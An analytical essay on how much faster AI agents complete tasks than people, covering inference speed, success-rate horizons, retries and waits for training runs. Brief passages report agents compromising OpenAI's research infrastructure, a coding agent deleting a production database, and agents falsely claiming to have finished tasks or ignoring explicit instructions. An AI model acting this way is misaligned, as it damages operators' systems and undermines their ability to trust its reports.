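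AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks. It found that token use rises as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If running time rose in proportion to tokens, the speed ratio would stay the same or rise as tasks got longer. With an exponent of 0.7, it would be three times as high for a 40-hour task as for a one-hour task. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's example of an hour-long task that uses millions of tokens and a week-long one that uses billions. That is a thousand times as many tokens for 40 times the human hours, which would make the ratio 25 times lower.

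Token counts are also an imperfect measure of time. McFadyen and colleagues' budgets, for example, count both the text a model reads and the text it writes, though models read much faster than they write. Steps may be a better guide. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on longer desktop tasks, found that agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. In Aggarwal and colleagues' timings, GPT-6 Astra at high effort sent about eight times as many batches of actions per task on OSWorld 2.0 as on the original OSWorld, and each batch took about 18 seconds instead of 15. Because each step took only slightly longer, the agent's speed ratio on longer tasks depends mainly on whether its number of steps grows faster than human time.

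Direct comparisons give mixed evidence on whether agents' speed advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent called CAI was 799 times as fast as human experts on "very easy" security challenges and about as fast as them on harder ones. These are apparently the developers' own figures, and harder challenges don't necessarily take longer. In Doria and colleagues' study, the agents had a larger advantage on the challenge that took people longer, but two challenges are too few to show a trend. Counting only successes may also distort the comparison, because the long tasks an agent completes are probably the ones that suit it best.

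The best way to measure the ratio of human time to agent time is to time the agent on tasks of several lengths. If it needs 12 minutes for a one-hour task, 48 minutes for a four-hour task and 3.2 hours for a 16-hour task, the ratio stays at 5. If the 16-hour task takes six hours instead, the ratio has fallen to 2.7, and 5 is too high for anything longer. Without such a test, a range is better than a single ratio. For a 40-hour task in text and code, ratios between 2 and 10 give an agent working time of 4 to 20 hours.

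## How fast a model can produce text, and what limits it

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so it cannot begin a token until it has chosen the one before. Reading the prompt is faster because the whole text already exists, so the model can process many tokens at once.

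A company with thousands of chips can therefore answer thousands of users at once, but it can't finish one long answer a thousand times sooner.

### What sets the time per token

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out these limits for Epoch AI. The simpler version of his formula is:

time per token = L · k · d + the larger of W/(n · B) and 2 · P · b/(n · C)

The first term is the time the chips spend exchanging results, where *L* is the number of layers in the model, *k* the number of exchanges per layer and *d* the delay per exchange. The time to read *W* bytes of weights from memory is *W*/(*n* · *B*), for *n* chips that each read *B* bytes a second. The last term is the time the arithmetic takes for *P* weights and *b* users served together, on chips that each perform *C* operations a second. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so only the slower one adds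 to the total time.

When few users share the chips, reading the model's weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, because the chips have to read them again for each new token. Suppose a token requires 100 GB of weights, spread over eight chips that each read 3.35 TB a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Together they read 26.8 TB a second, so each token takes at least 3.7 milliseconds, which allows about 270 tokens a second. The whole model may be much larger than 100 GB, since many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for any one token.

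Real services don't reach this limit. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about 75% of their rated memory speed, which raises the reading time to 5 milliseconds. Each chip also holds only a slice of every layer, so the chips have to combine their partial results before continuing. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer, or 320 per token in a model with 80 layers. Starting each exchange takes about 6.8 microseconds and starting the calculation that goes with it takes about 4, which adds about 3.5 milliseconds per token. This brings the total to 8.4 milliseconds per token, or about 120 tokens a second.

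Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights from memory but lengthens the time spent exchanging data between chips, so beyond some number of chips the model gets slower. For Meta's Llama 3 70B with compressed weights, Erdil puts the peak speed at 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s. He also finds that doubling memory speed alone cuts the time per token by 20% or less when the text is short. For models that use all their weights on every token, speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast.

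After reading the weights once, the chips can produce the next token for many users. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can serve about 300 users before the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. In practice, adding users causes delays before that point because the chips have more data to exchange.

Each user's text also adds to the time spent reading memory. A model stores intermediate results for every token in the text and reads them back each time it generates a new token. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2 has to read 36 GB of these results per new token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. In the eight-chip example at full memory speed, one user with that much stored text would raise the reading time from 3.7 to 5.1 milliseconds, and ten such users would raise it to 17 milliseconds. An agent's record of its own work grows during a long run, so its text generation slows down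 unless the harness shortens the record. Newer designs reduce this slowdown. DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores about a sixth as much per token.

### Drafting tokens with a smaller model

Speculative decoding speeds up generation because a model can check several proposed tokens in about the time it needs to write one. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model computes probabilities for all of them in a single pass. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the small model gave it *q*, the system accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone.

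Erdil estimates that if each drafted token has a probability α of being accepted, a draft of γ tokens yields (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens on average, or 2.95 when α = 0.8 and γ = 4. If the large model needs 8.4 milliseconds for its pass and the small one needs 1 millisecond per token, a round takes 12.4 milliseconds. That is 4.2 milliseconds per token, twice as fast as the large model alone. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models, depending on the prompt. In his model, drafting also doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, at a slightly higher cost per token.

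### The fastest services and what speed costs

A provider can also generate each user's text faster by serving fewer users per group of chips, but then each user pays for a larger share of the hardware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists output at $50 per million tokens. The Batch and Flex services cost half as much, and Fast mode costs twice as much. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises speeds up to 2.5 times higher.

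Two services introduced in 2026 are faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes a similar mode for GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both sources give the vendors' own figures for maximum speed. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, reports on a lighter OpenAI model, and the newsletter article *The Sol Also Rises* gives a rough figure for Anthropic's fast mode. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page is a useful check because it reports the median speed of real requests through Vercel's service.

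| Service | Tokens per second | Speed relative to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | 84 (median) | not given | Vercel |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | not given | *The Sol Also Rises* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 2.5 × standard | Edwards |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | not given | up to 8 × standard | Harris (Nvidia) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 14 × standard | OpenAI |
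| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | about 15 × its predecessor | Edwards |

OpenAI's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet are aiming for up to 3,000 tokens a second, according to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026).

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory on the chip. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on the Cerebras website, Er (2026) attributes the speed to keeping the model's weights in that memory, so that the chip doesn't have to fetch them from slower memory for every token. Erdil's analysis suggests this is only part of the explanation. Groq's chips read memory up to 24 times as fast as an H100, yet the services using them were only two to three times as fast as the best services on Nvidia chips. A wafer-sized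 chip probably also gains because fewer of the exchanges have to leave the chip.

### Whether clock speed shows that AIs think faster

Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that comparing a chip's clock with the firing rate of neurons does not show that AIs think millions of times faster than humans. A graphics chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, while neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, but a tick is far too short for any useful step of a model's calculation. On Nvidia's older A100, fetching a number from even the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of these in a row, so each token takes at least 20 milliseconds,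 which limits the model to about 50 tokens a second.

The services in the table are now faster than that estimate, but his point about clocks still holds. Even at 750 tokens a second, a one-gigahertz chip runs about 1.3 million clock cycles per token.

Erdil prefers to compare the total arithmetic that brains and chips can do. A common estimate for the brain is 10^15 operations a second, about the same as one H100. That would be enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so he argues that they don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

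Commenters replied that the comparison should be how long a model and a person take to do the same work. If only one of them can do a task, neither is faster. On tasks both could do, one commenter estimated that models were 10 to 100 times faster. Erdil agreed that models write faster, at about 20 words a second compared with one for a person typing quickly. But he objected that speed comparisons must account for quality, or else a pocket calculator would count as thinking faster than GPT-4. He also pointed out that AI isn't always faster at tasks it can do. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had far more time.

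The commenters' measure, the speed ratio *s*, is better for predicting elapsed time. It requires the agent and the person to reach the same result. Total arithmetic matters more for estimating how much thinking all the world's chips could do at once. Writing speed alone would put *s* far too high. By Erdil's conversion, 84 tokens a second is about 34 words a second, or 34 times a fast typist's speed, while the agents timed on text and code were only about 4 to 9 times as fast as people. Agents write out a lot of reasoning that a person would do silently, and they spend part of their time running commands.

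### How much thinking fits into one token

A model also does some thinking without writing it down, because every token involves a pass through all its layers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure how much thinking the model can do without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra to answer immediately and checked that it wrote no reasoning first. They used 31 sets of short-answer questions with known or estimated human completion times, including mathematics, chess problems and logic puzzles.

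They estimate a 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. AISI estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. The previous model they tested, GPT-5.5, had a horizon of three minutes.

The 19-minute estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the model would fail long problems. GPT-6 Astra got at least 98% on 10 sets of questions, and too few of the problems were long enough to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the actual results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, counted them all as failures, and got 19 minutes. A commenter objected that the original data don't support this assumption. The researchers replied that it would be surprising if the model could do such long problems without writing anything down, and that it already fails many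 shorter puzzles. The horizon also varies widely by subject, from about 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to more than two hours for one sabotage-spotting task.

According to Vercel's figures for Fast mode, GPT-6 Astra takes a median of 1.1 seconds to produce its first token. If that token answers a question that would take a person 20 minutes, the model is about 1,100 times as fast as the person. At an 80% success rate, the horizon without written reasoning falls to about 1.5 minutes, and the model is only about 80 times as fast.

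These ratios do not apply to ordinary agent work, which takes many more tokens. An agent with *s* = 5 spends 12 minutes on a one-hour task. At 84 tokens a second, it could write about 60,000 tokens in that time, or about 1,000 for every minute of human work. Because the number of tokens per minute of human work varies, converting a token speed into a speed ratio requires knowing how many tokens the task needs.

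The number of tokens a model uses can matter as much as its speed. In an internal test by GitLab, which makes software for developers, GPT-6 Astra finished a typical run 43.4% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 42.7% fewer tokens. It also solved fewer of the tasks, 63.3% compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why doubling token speed does not halve a run

Suppose a run takes ten hours, with six spent generating text and four running tools such as compilers and tests. Doubling the token speed cuts the six hours to three, so the run takes seven hours and is 10/7 = 1.43 times as fast. If the model generated tokens 14 times as fast, the run would take 4.4 hours and be 2.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, no token speed could bring it below the four hours spent running tools.

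Er reports that in Cerebras's own tests on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although it generates tokens up to 14 times as fast. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time went on things that did not speed up.

A faster service therefore raises *s* by less than its advertised speed suggests, and it reduces the elapsed time by even less. In the two-hour log from the previous section, the agent worked for 48 minutes on a task that took a person 240 minutes. Suppose it spent 40 of those 48 minutes generating text and eight running short commands. Doubling the token speed cuts its working time to 28 minutes and raises *s* from 5 to 8.6. But the test runs and the approval still take 72 minutes, so the whole job takes 100 minutes instead of 120.

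The delay before the first token can also add up, because an agent usually sends the model a new request after each tool result. A delay of 1.1 seconds on each of 1,000 requests adds 18 minutes, however fast the model produces text after that.

OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. OpenAI expects Ultrafast to let them go through several rounds in one working day. That could work if the agent spends most of the night writing code and analysing data, but not if the experiments themselves take all night to run.

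## Choosing a success rate and allowing for retries

The elapsed times so far assume that the agent succeeds. On a task at the agent's 50% horizon, an overnight run has only an even chance of producing a usable result.

METR's headline figures use 50% because it is the easiest rate to estimate. The choice hardly matters for forecasting, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. Someone who leaves an agent alone overnight usually needs a higher rate, and how much higher depends on how serious a failure would be. If a test catches failures within minutes and the agent can start again, 50% may be enough. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) thinks real work often needs 95% or more, but is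 unsure of the right figure in general.

### A constant rate of failure

The simplest way to get from one success rate to another comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. For an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is then:

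P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is the agent's half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. That would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of steps in which failing any one step fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

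Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*, which is h · log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32*h*, the 90% horizon 0.15*h* and the 99% horizon about *h*/70. The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
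| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |
| Ord's model | | | 0.32 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's measured estimate.

### Why the measured ratios are lower

Some of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too shallow, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A separate correction for errors in the human times gave a 50% horizon of 7 h 38 min and an 80% horizon of 1 h 16 min, a ratio of 0.17. With either correction, the ratio of the 80% horizon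 to the 50% horizon is still well below 0.32.

Another explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which replaces *t*/*h* in Ord's formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. A *k* below 1 means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for the people METR timed. With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents do worse than his first model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

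But the same curve can appear when the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 40 hours. Each task fits Ord's model exactly. Together, the tasks have a 50% horizon of just under four hours and an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Short tasks fail more often than expected because some of them are hard for their length, and the long tasks that succeed are mostly easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve can't show whether failure rates rise, fall or stay constant within a task.

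Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether agents get steadier as they work or tasks just differ in difficulty, because an agent tends to fail every time at a task that is unusually hard for it. Zhao compared how often two runs both succeed with how often one does, and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises. In the newer data, the findings depended on the source of the human times, and the analysis rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Differences between tasks are at least as good an explanation as agents getting steadier.

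Tasks of the same length seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Moss (2026) estimates in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as an average task 4.7 times as long. In his analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but less than a minute for tasks picked at random. METR's researchers replied that their figure of 15 minutes is closer in meaning to his figure for randomly picked tasks. One statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models, so Moss's low figure may be too pessimistic.

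### Horizons at higher success rates

For planning, a measured 80% horizon is better than one calculated from Ord's formula. For other rates, METR's curve gives:

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The slope *β* is set to 0.84 so that the 80% horizon matches Claude Mythos Preview's. The last column assumes the agent works five times as fast as a person.

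| Success rate | Human time, Ord's model | Human time, METR's curve | Agent working time, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 3.2 h |
| 80% | 5.2 h | 3.1 h | 37 min |
| 90% | 2.4 h | 1.2 h | 14 min |
| 95% | 1.2 h | 29 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 50 s |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the agent's working time from over three hours to little more than half an hour. The bottom rows are only illustrations. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. Ord points out that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and that we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

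If the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon with a fixed delay. For a ratio of 0.19, that delay is 2.4 doublings. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, in about nine months agents would have an 80% success rate on tasks of the length they now complete 50% of the time.

### Speed brings failures sooner

Ord measures the half-life in human time, not clock time. If the chance of failure depends on the amount of work done, a faster agent is just as likely to finish a given task, but its failures happen sooner. At *s* = 5, an agent gets through a half-life of 16 hours of human time in 3.2 hours of clock time. A person with the same failure rate per hour of work would have an even chance of working two eight-hour days without failing.

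A faster agent is therefore less likely to get through a fixed stretch of time on one connected task. In 24 hours without waits, an agent at *s* = 5 does 120 human hours of work, or 7.5 half-lives. Ord's model gives it a 0.6% chance of success, while METR's curve with the slope used above gives 15%. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the shape of the curve beyond the horizon. Both leave out failures caused by the length of the run itself, such as losing track of instructions.

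### How far retries can make up for a short horizon

An agent that works faster than a person also has time to retry. At *s* = 5, a 16-hour task with no waits takes the agent 3.2 hours, so it can make five attempts in a row in the time a person needs for one. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%.

This works less well for tasks beyond the horizon. With independent attempts and Ord's model, an agent needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If each one takes the full *t*/*s* hours, the expected time until success is:

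(t/s) · 2^(t/h)

The agent's expected time, including retries, equals the person's time when *t* = h · log₂(s). At *s* = 5 and a 16-hour horizon, this happens on tasks of about 37 human hours. Doubling the agent's speed raises that to 53 hours, an increase of one horizon, while doubling its horizon raises it to 74. On a 48-hour task, the agent at *s* = 5 needs eight attempts of 9.6 hours on average, or 77 hours. That is more than the person's 48 working hours, but the agent would still finish in fewer days because it works at night.

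Waits make each retry take longer. With the four-hour training run from the earlier example, one attempt takes 6.4 hours and five take 32. Testing the work partway through shortens retries, because the agent repeats only the parts that fail. If the 16-hour task without waits splits into four parts, each with its own reliable test, each part succeeds 84% of the time on Ord's model. The agent then finishes in 3.8 hours on average, compared with 6.4 hours if it has to restart the whole task after each failure.

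### Attempts that fail together

All of these calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon of 2 h 17 min at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. If each attempt at those tasks has a 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed on 1/3 + (1/3) · (31/32) of all the tasks, or about 66%.

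| Attempts | Independent, 50% each | GPT-5's pattern | Time for a 16-hour task at s = 5, no waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 3.2 h |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 6.4 h |
| 3 | 88% | 63% | 9.6 h |
| 5 | 97% | 66% | 16 h |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 32 h |

With this pattern, each failure is also evidence that the agent can't do the task. After one failure, the next attempt has a 17% chance of success. After three failures, the chance is 6%, and another 3.2 hours is probably better spent on something else.

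METR's wider data also show that repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Fithian and Nguyen found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Repeated runs also tend to agree in other kinds of work. *AeroCopilotBench* tests models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, and in its 2026 results only 30.6% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes over three runs. Many of the failures were slips rather than a lack of ability. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missed in a failed run were steps the same model completed in another run of the same task.

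The 67% limit is probably too low, however, because "always fails" only means that the agent failed every time METR ran it, usually six to eight times. An agent with a 5% chance of success on a task would fail six times in a row 74% of the time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 52% of single attempts and solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its attempts had been independent, with the same odds on every task, that last figure would have been 0.03%. Because the benefit of retries varies so much between models and kinds of work, 66% after five attempts is a safer assumption for an untested agent than 97%.

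### When retrying is safe

Retries help only if there is a way to tell a good result from a bad one. The agent's own claim to have finished is poor evidence, since most such claims in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* came from runs that never passed the check. Suppose a test accepts every correct result and 20% of wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first result that passes. With GPT-5's pattern, allowing up to five attempts instead of one raises the share of tasks that end with a correct result from 50% to 61%. It also raises the share that end with a wrong result that passed the test from 10% to 28%. Most of those are tasks the agent can't do, where each new attempt is another chance for a wrong result to pass.

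For retries to be safe, a failed attempt must also do no lasting harm. Li and colleagues reset the business records before each attempt, but a company's live systems do not reset themselves. Many of the failed attempts in their tests ended normally after making valid changes to the records, so neither the agent's last message nor its tool calls would have revealed the problem. On a live system, a second attempt would start from the altered records and might issue the same refund again. Some damage makes another attempt impossible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025. An agent that works on a copy, with a saved state to go back to, can retry without these risks. A sent email or a cleared payment cannot be restored from a saved state, so the relevant success rate for those tasks is that of a single attempt.

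## Waiting for training runs, tests and other computer jobs

A compiler, a test suite or a training run takes as long for an agent as for a person on the same machine. The agent often needs the result before it can continue.

Most of these waits are short. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed coding agents on 144 tasks. Reading or editing a file took less than half a second, and shell commands, which agents usually use to compile and test code, took 4 to 6 seconds on average. Web searches are less predictable. On BrowseComp, a test that requires a lot of searching, *SPORK* (2026) found that the median tool call took 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

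Training runs last from minutes to months. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The run took about 45 minutes in May 2024 and now takes under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…*. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for DeepSeek-V3 took just under two months on 2,048 chips.

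Other waits depend on what else is happening on the machines. A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a given period, so an agent that reaches it may wait a few seconds if the cap is per minute, or the rest of the day if it is daily. An agent queuing for chips has to wait for the jobs ahead of it to finish. Sometimes the machines are unavailable altogether. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

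### The share of a run that goes to computer jobs

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The agents took 2,783 hours in total to answer requests. Running tools took about 60% of that time and generating text took about 41%, so the two presumably overlapped a little.

Only 4% of tool calls lasted longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of the tool time. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time per request was 0.3 seconds. The 99th percentiles, each measured separately, were 44 minutes for the whole request, 34 minutes for tool time and 14 minutes for text generation, so long requests seem to be long mainly because of tools. An overnight run is probably more like these long requests than like the median one.

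The 60% also includes some time not spent on computer jobs. Claude Code's tools include one that asks the user a question and one that hands work to another agent. In Codex, where the logs are more detailed, about 19% of tool time passed outside the commands themselves. Zhu and colleagues suspect that part of this time was spent waiting for permission to run commands.

Tools take a much smaller share of the running time on benchmarks. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71% to 98% of the running time across several benchmarks, which leaves 2% to 29% for tools.

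| Work | Share of time spent on tools | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' everyday use of coding agents | 60% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Searching and reading web pages (BrowseComp) | 37% | *SPORK* |
| Questions that need web searches (GAIA) | 19% | *SPORK* |
| Database requests with a simulated delay | 16% | *SPORK* |
| Coding tasks, including start-up | 13–24%, plus 31–48% for start-up | *AgentCgroup* |
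| Several agent benchmarks | 2–29% | *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* |

Benchmark tasks are mostly small and self-contained, while the developers in *TraceLab* were building and evaluating whole systems, so the 60% figure is more relevant to a long research project. However, it comes from one group of computer scientists.

The formula for elapsed time needs *w*, the waiting share of the person's time. If waits take up a fraction *v* of the agent's run, and a person would have started the same jobs, then:

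w = v / (v + s · (1 − v))

When *s* = 5, *w* is 23% for a log that is 60% waiting and less than 4% for a log that is 16% waiting.

### A project with 60 hours of training

Suppose a machine-learning project needs 40 human hours of thought and six training runs of ten hours each, and the researcher must see the result of each run before planning the next. Someone who thought at human speed around the clock, and did nothing during the runs, would need 100 hours. An agent at *s* = 5 does the thinking in eight hours and finishes the project in 68. At *s* = 50, it finishes in 60.8 hours.

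A real researcher has to sleep. Suppose she divides the 40 hours of work into seven equal blocks, before, between and after the training runs. She works one block each weekday, and the runs take place in the evening and overnight. If she and an agent both start at 9 a.m. on a Monday, she finishes on Tuesday afternoon of the following week. An agent that works at her speed but resumes as soon as each run ends finishes at 1 p.m. on the first Friday. An agent at *s* = 5 finishes at 5 a.m. on the first Thursday. Working nights and weekends saves about four days, and working five times as fast saves another 32 hours.

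For the purpose of choosing a success rate, this project is closer to a 40-hour task than a 100-hour one, because doubling the length of a training run does not make the reasoning harder.

Even an infinitely fast agent would save only eight hours compared with the agent at *s* = 5. Shortening each run by 80 minutes would save just as much. Changes to the runs therefore matter far more than changes to the agent:

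| Change to the project | Elapsed time at s = 5 | Elapsed time at s = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 h | 60.8 h |
| Two-hour queue before each run | 80 h | 72.8 h |
| A quarter of the thinking done during runs | 66 h | 60.6 h |
| Three of the six runs stopped after three hours | 47 h | 39.8 h |
| First five runs cut to five hours each | 43 h | 35.8 h |
| Runs done in pairs | 38 h | 30.8 h |
| All six runs at once | 18 h | 10.8 h |

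Shorter runs usually use a smaller model or less data, and an improvement that works at a small scale may disappear at a larger one, so the last run in the example keeps its full length. Small improvements are also hard to tell from chance. When METR set AI models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

Agents may also give up on an idea after a quick but unreliable test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents proposed some directions that expert reviewers found impressive, then quickly rejected them based on low-quality or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. Both agents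 stopped hours before the deadline, having spent less than half of their budget for model use, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. More patience might have helped, though the agents had other problems, such as ignoring explicit instructions.

Stopping a run early has a similar risk. Some training methods start slowly and overtake the others later, and an agent that stops every slow starter will never find out which ones would have.

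Running experiments in pairs takes the same number of chip-hours but twice as many chips at once, and the agent has to choose the second experiment without knowing the result of the first. Running all six together makes sense only if the agent would have chosen the same six anyway. If not, the other five runs may be wasted once the first result is known, and the agent has to start again.

Doing other work during the runs saves little time here, because a fast agent has little else to do. The agent at *s* = 5 has eight hours of thinking to fit into 60 hours of waiting, and most of that thinking depends on the results. It could guess a result and carry on, but it would have to discard the work if it guessed wrong. A second project would fill the time better but wouldn't finish the first any sooner. OpenAI similarly shifted its chips to other work in August 2026. After it restricted where its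 Astra model could run, the computing assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

For shorter jobs, the usual remedy is caching, or keeping earlier results for reuse. A compiler can reuse the parts of a program that haven't changed, and a provider can keep environments ready for agents. Removing start-up time altogether would make the coding tasks in *AgentCgroup* 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, by the paper's figures. Idle environments take up memory, though, and an outdated cache can make broken code appear to work.

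*SPORK* proposes starting tools before the agent would normally call them. This works well for web searches, which do no harm if the agent turns out not to need them, but it would be a bad way to send emails. It also does little for a ten-hour training run, because it saves only a few seconds.

### OpenAI's measurements of its research agents

Some of the best figures on agents in machine-learning research come from OpenAI, which measured how its own staff use them. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the researchers' working time.

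By October, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). The August figure is per working day. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure is equivalent to about 8 per working day, roughly two and a half times the August figure.

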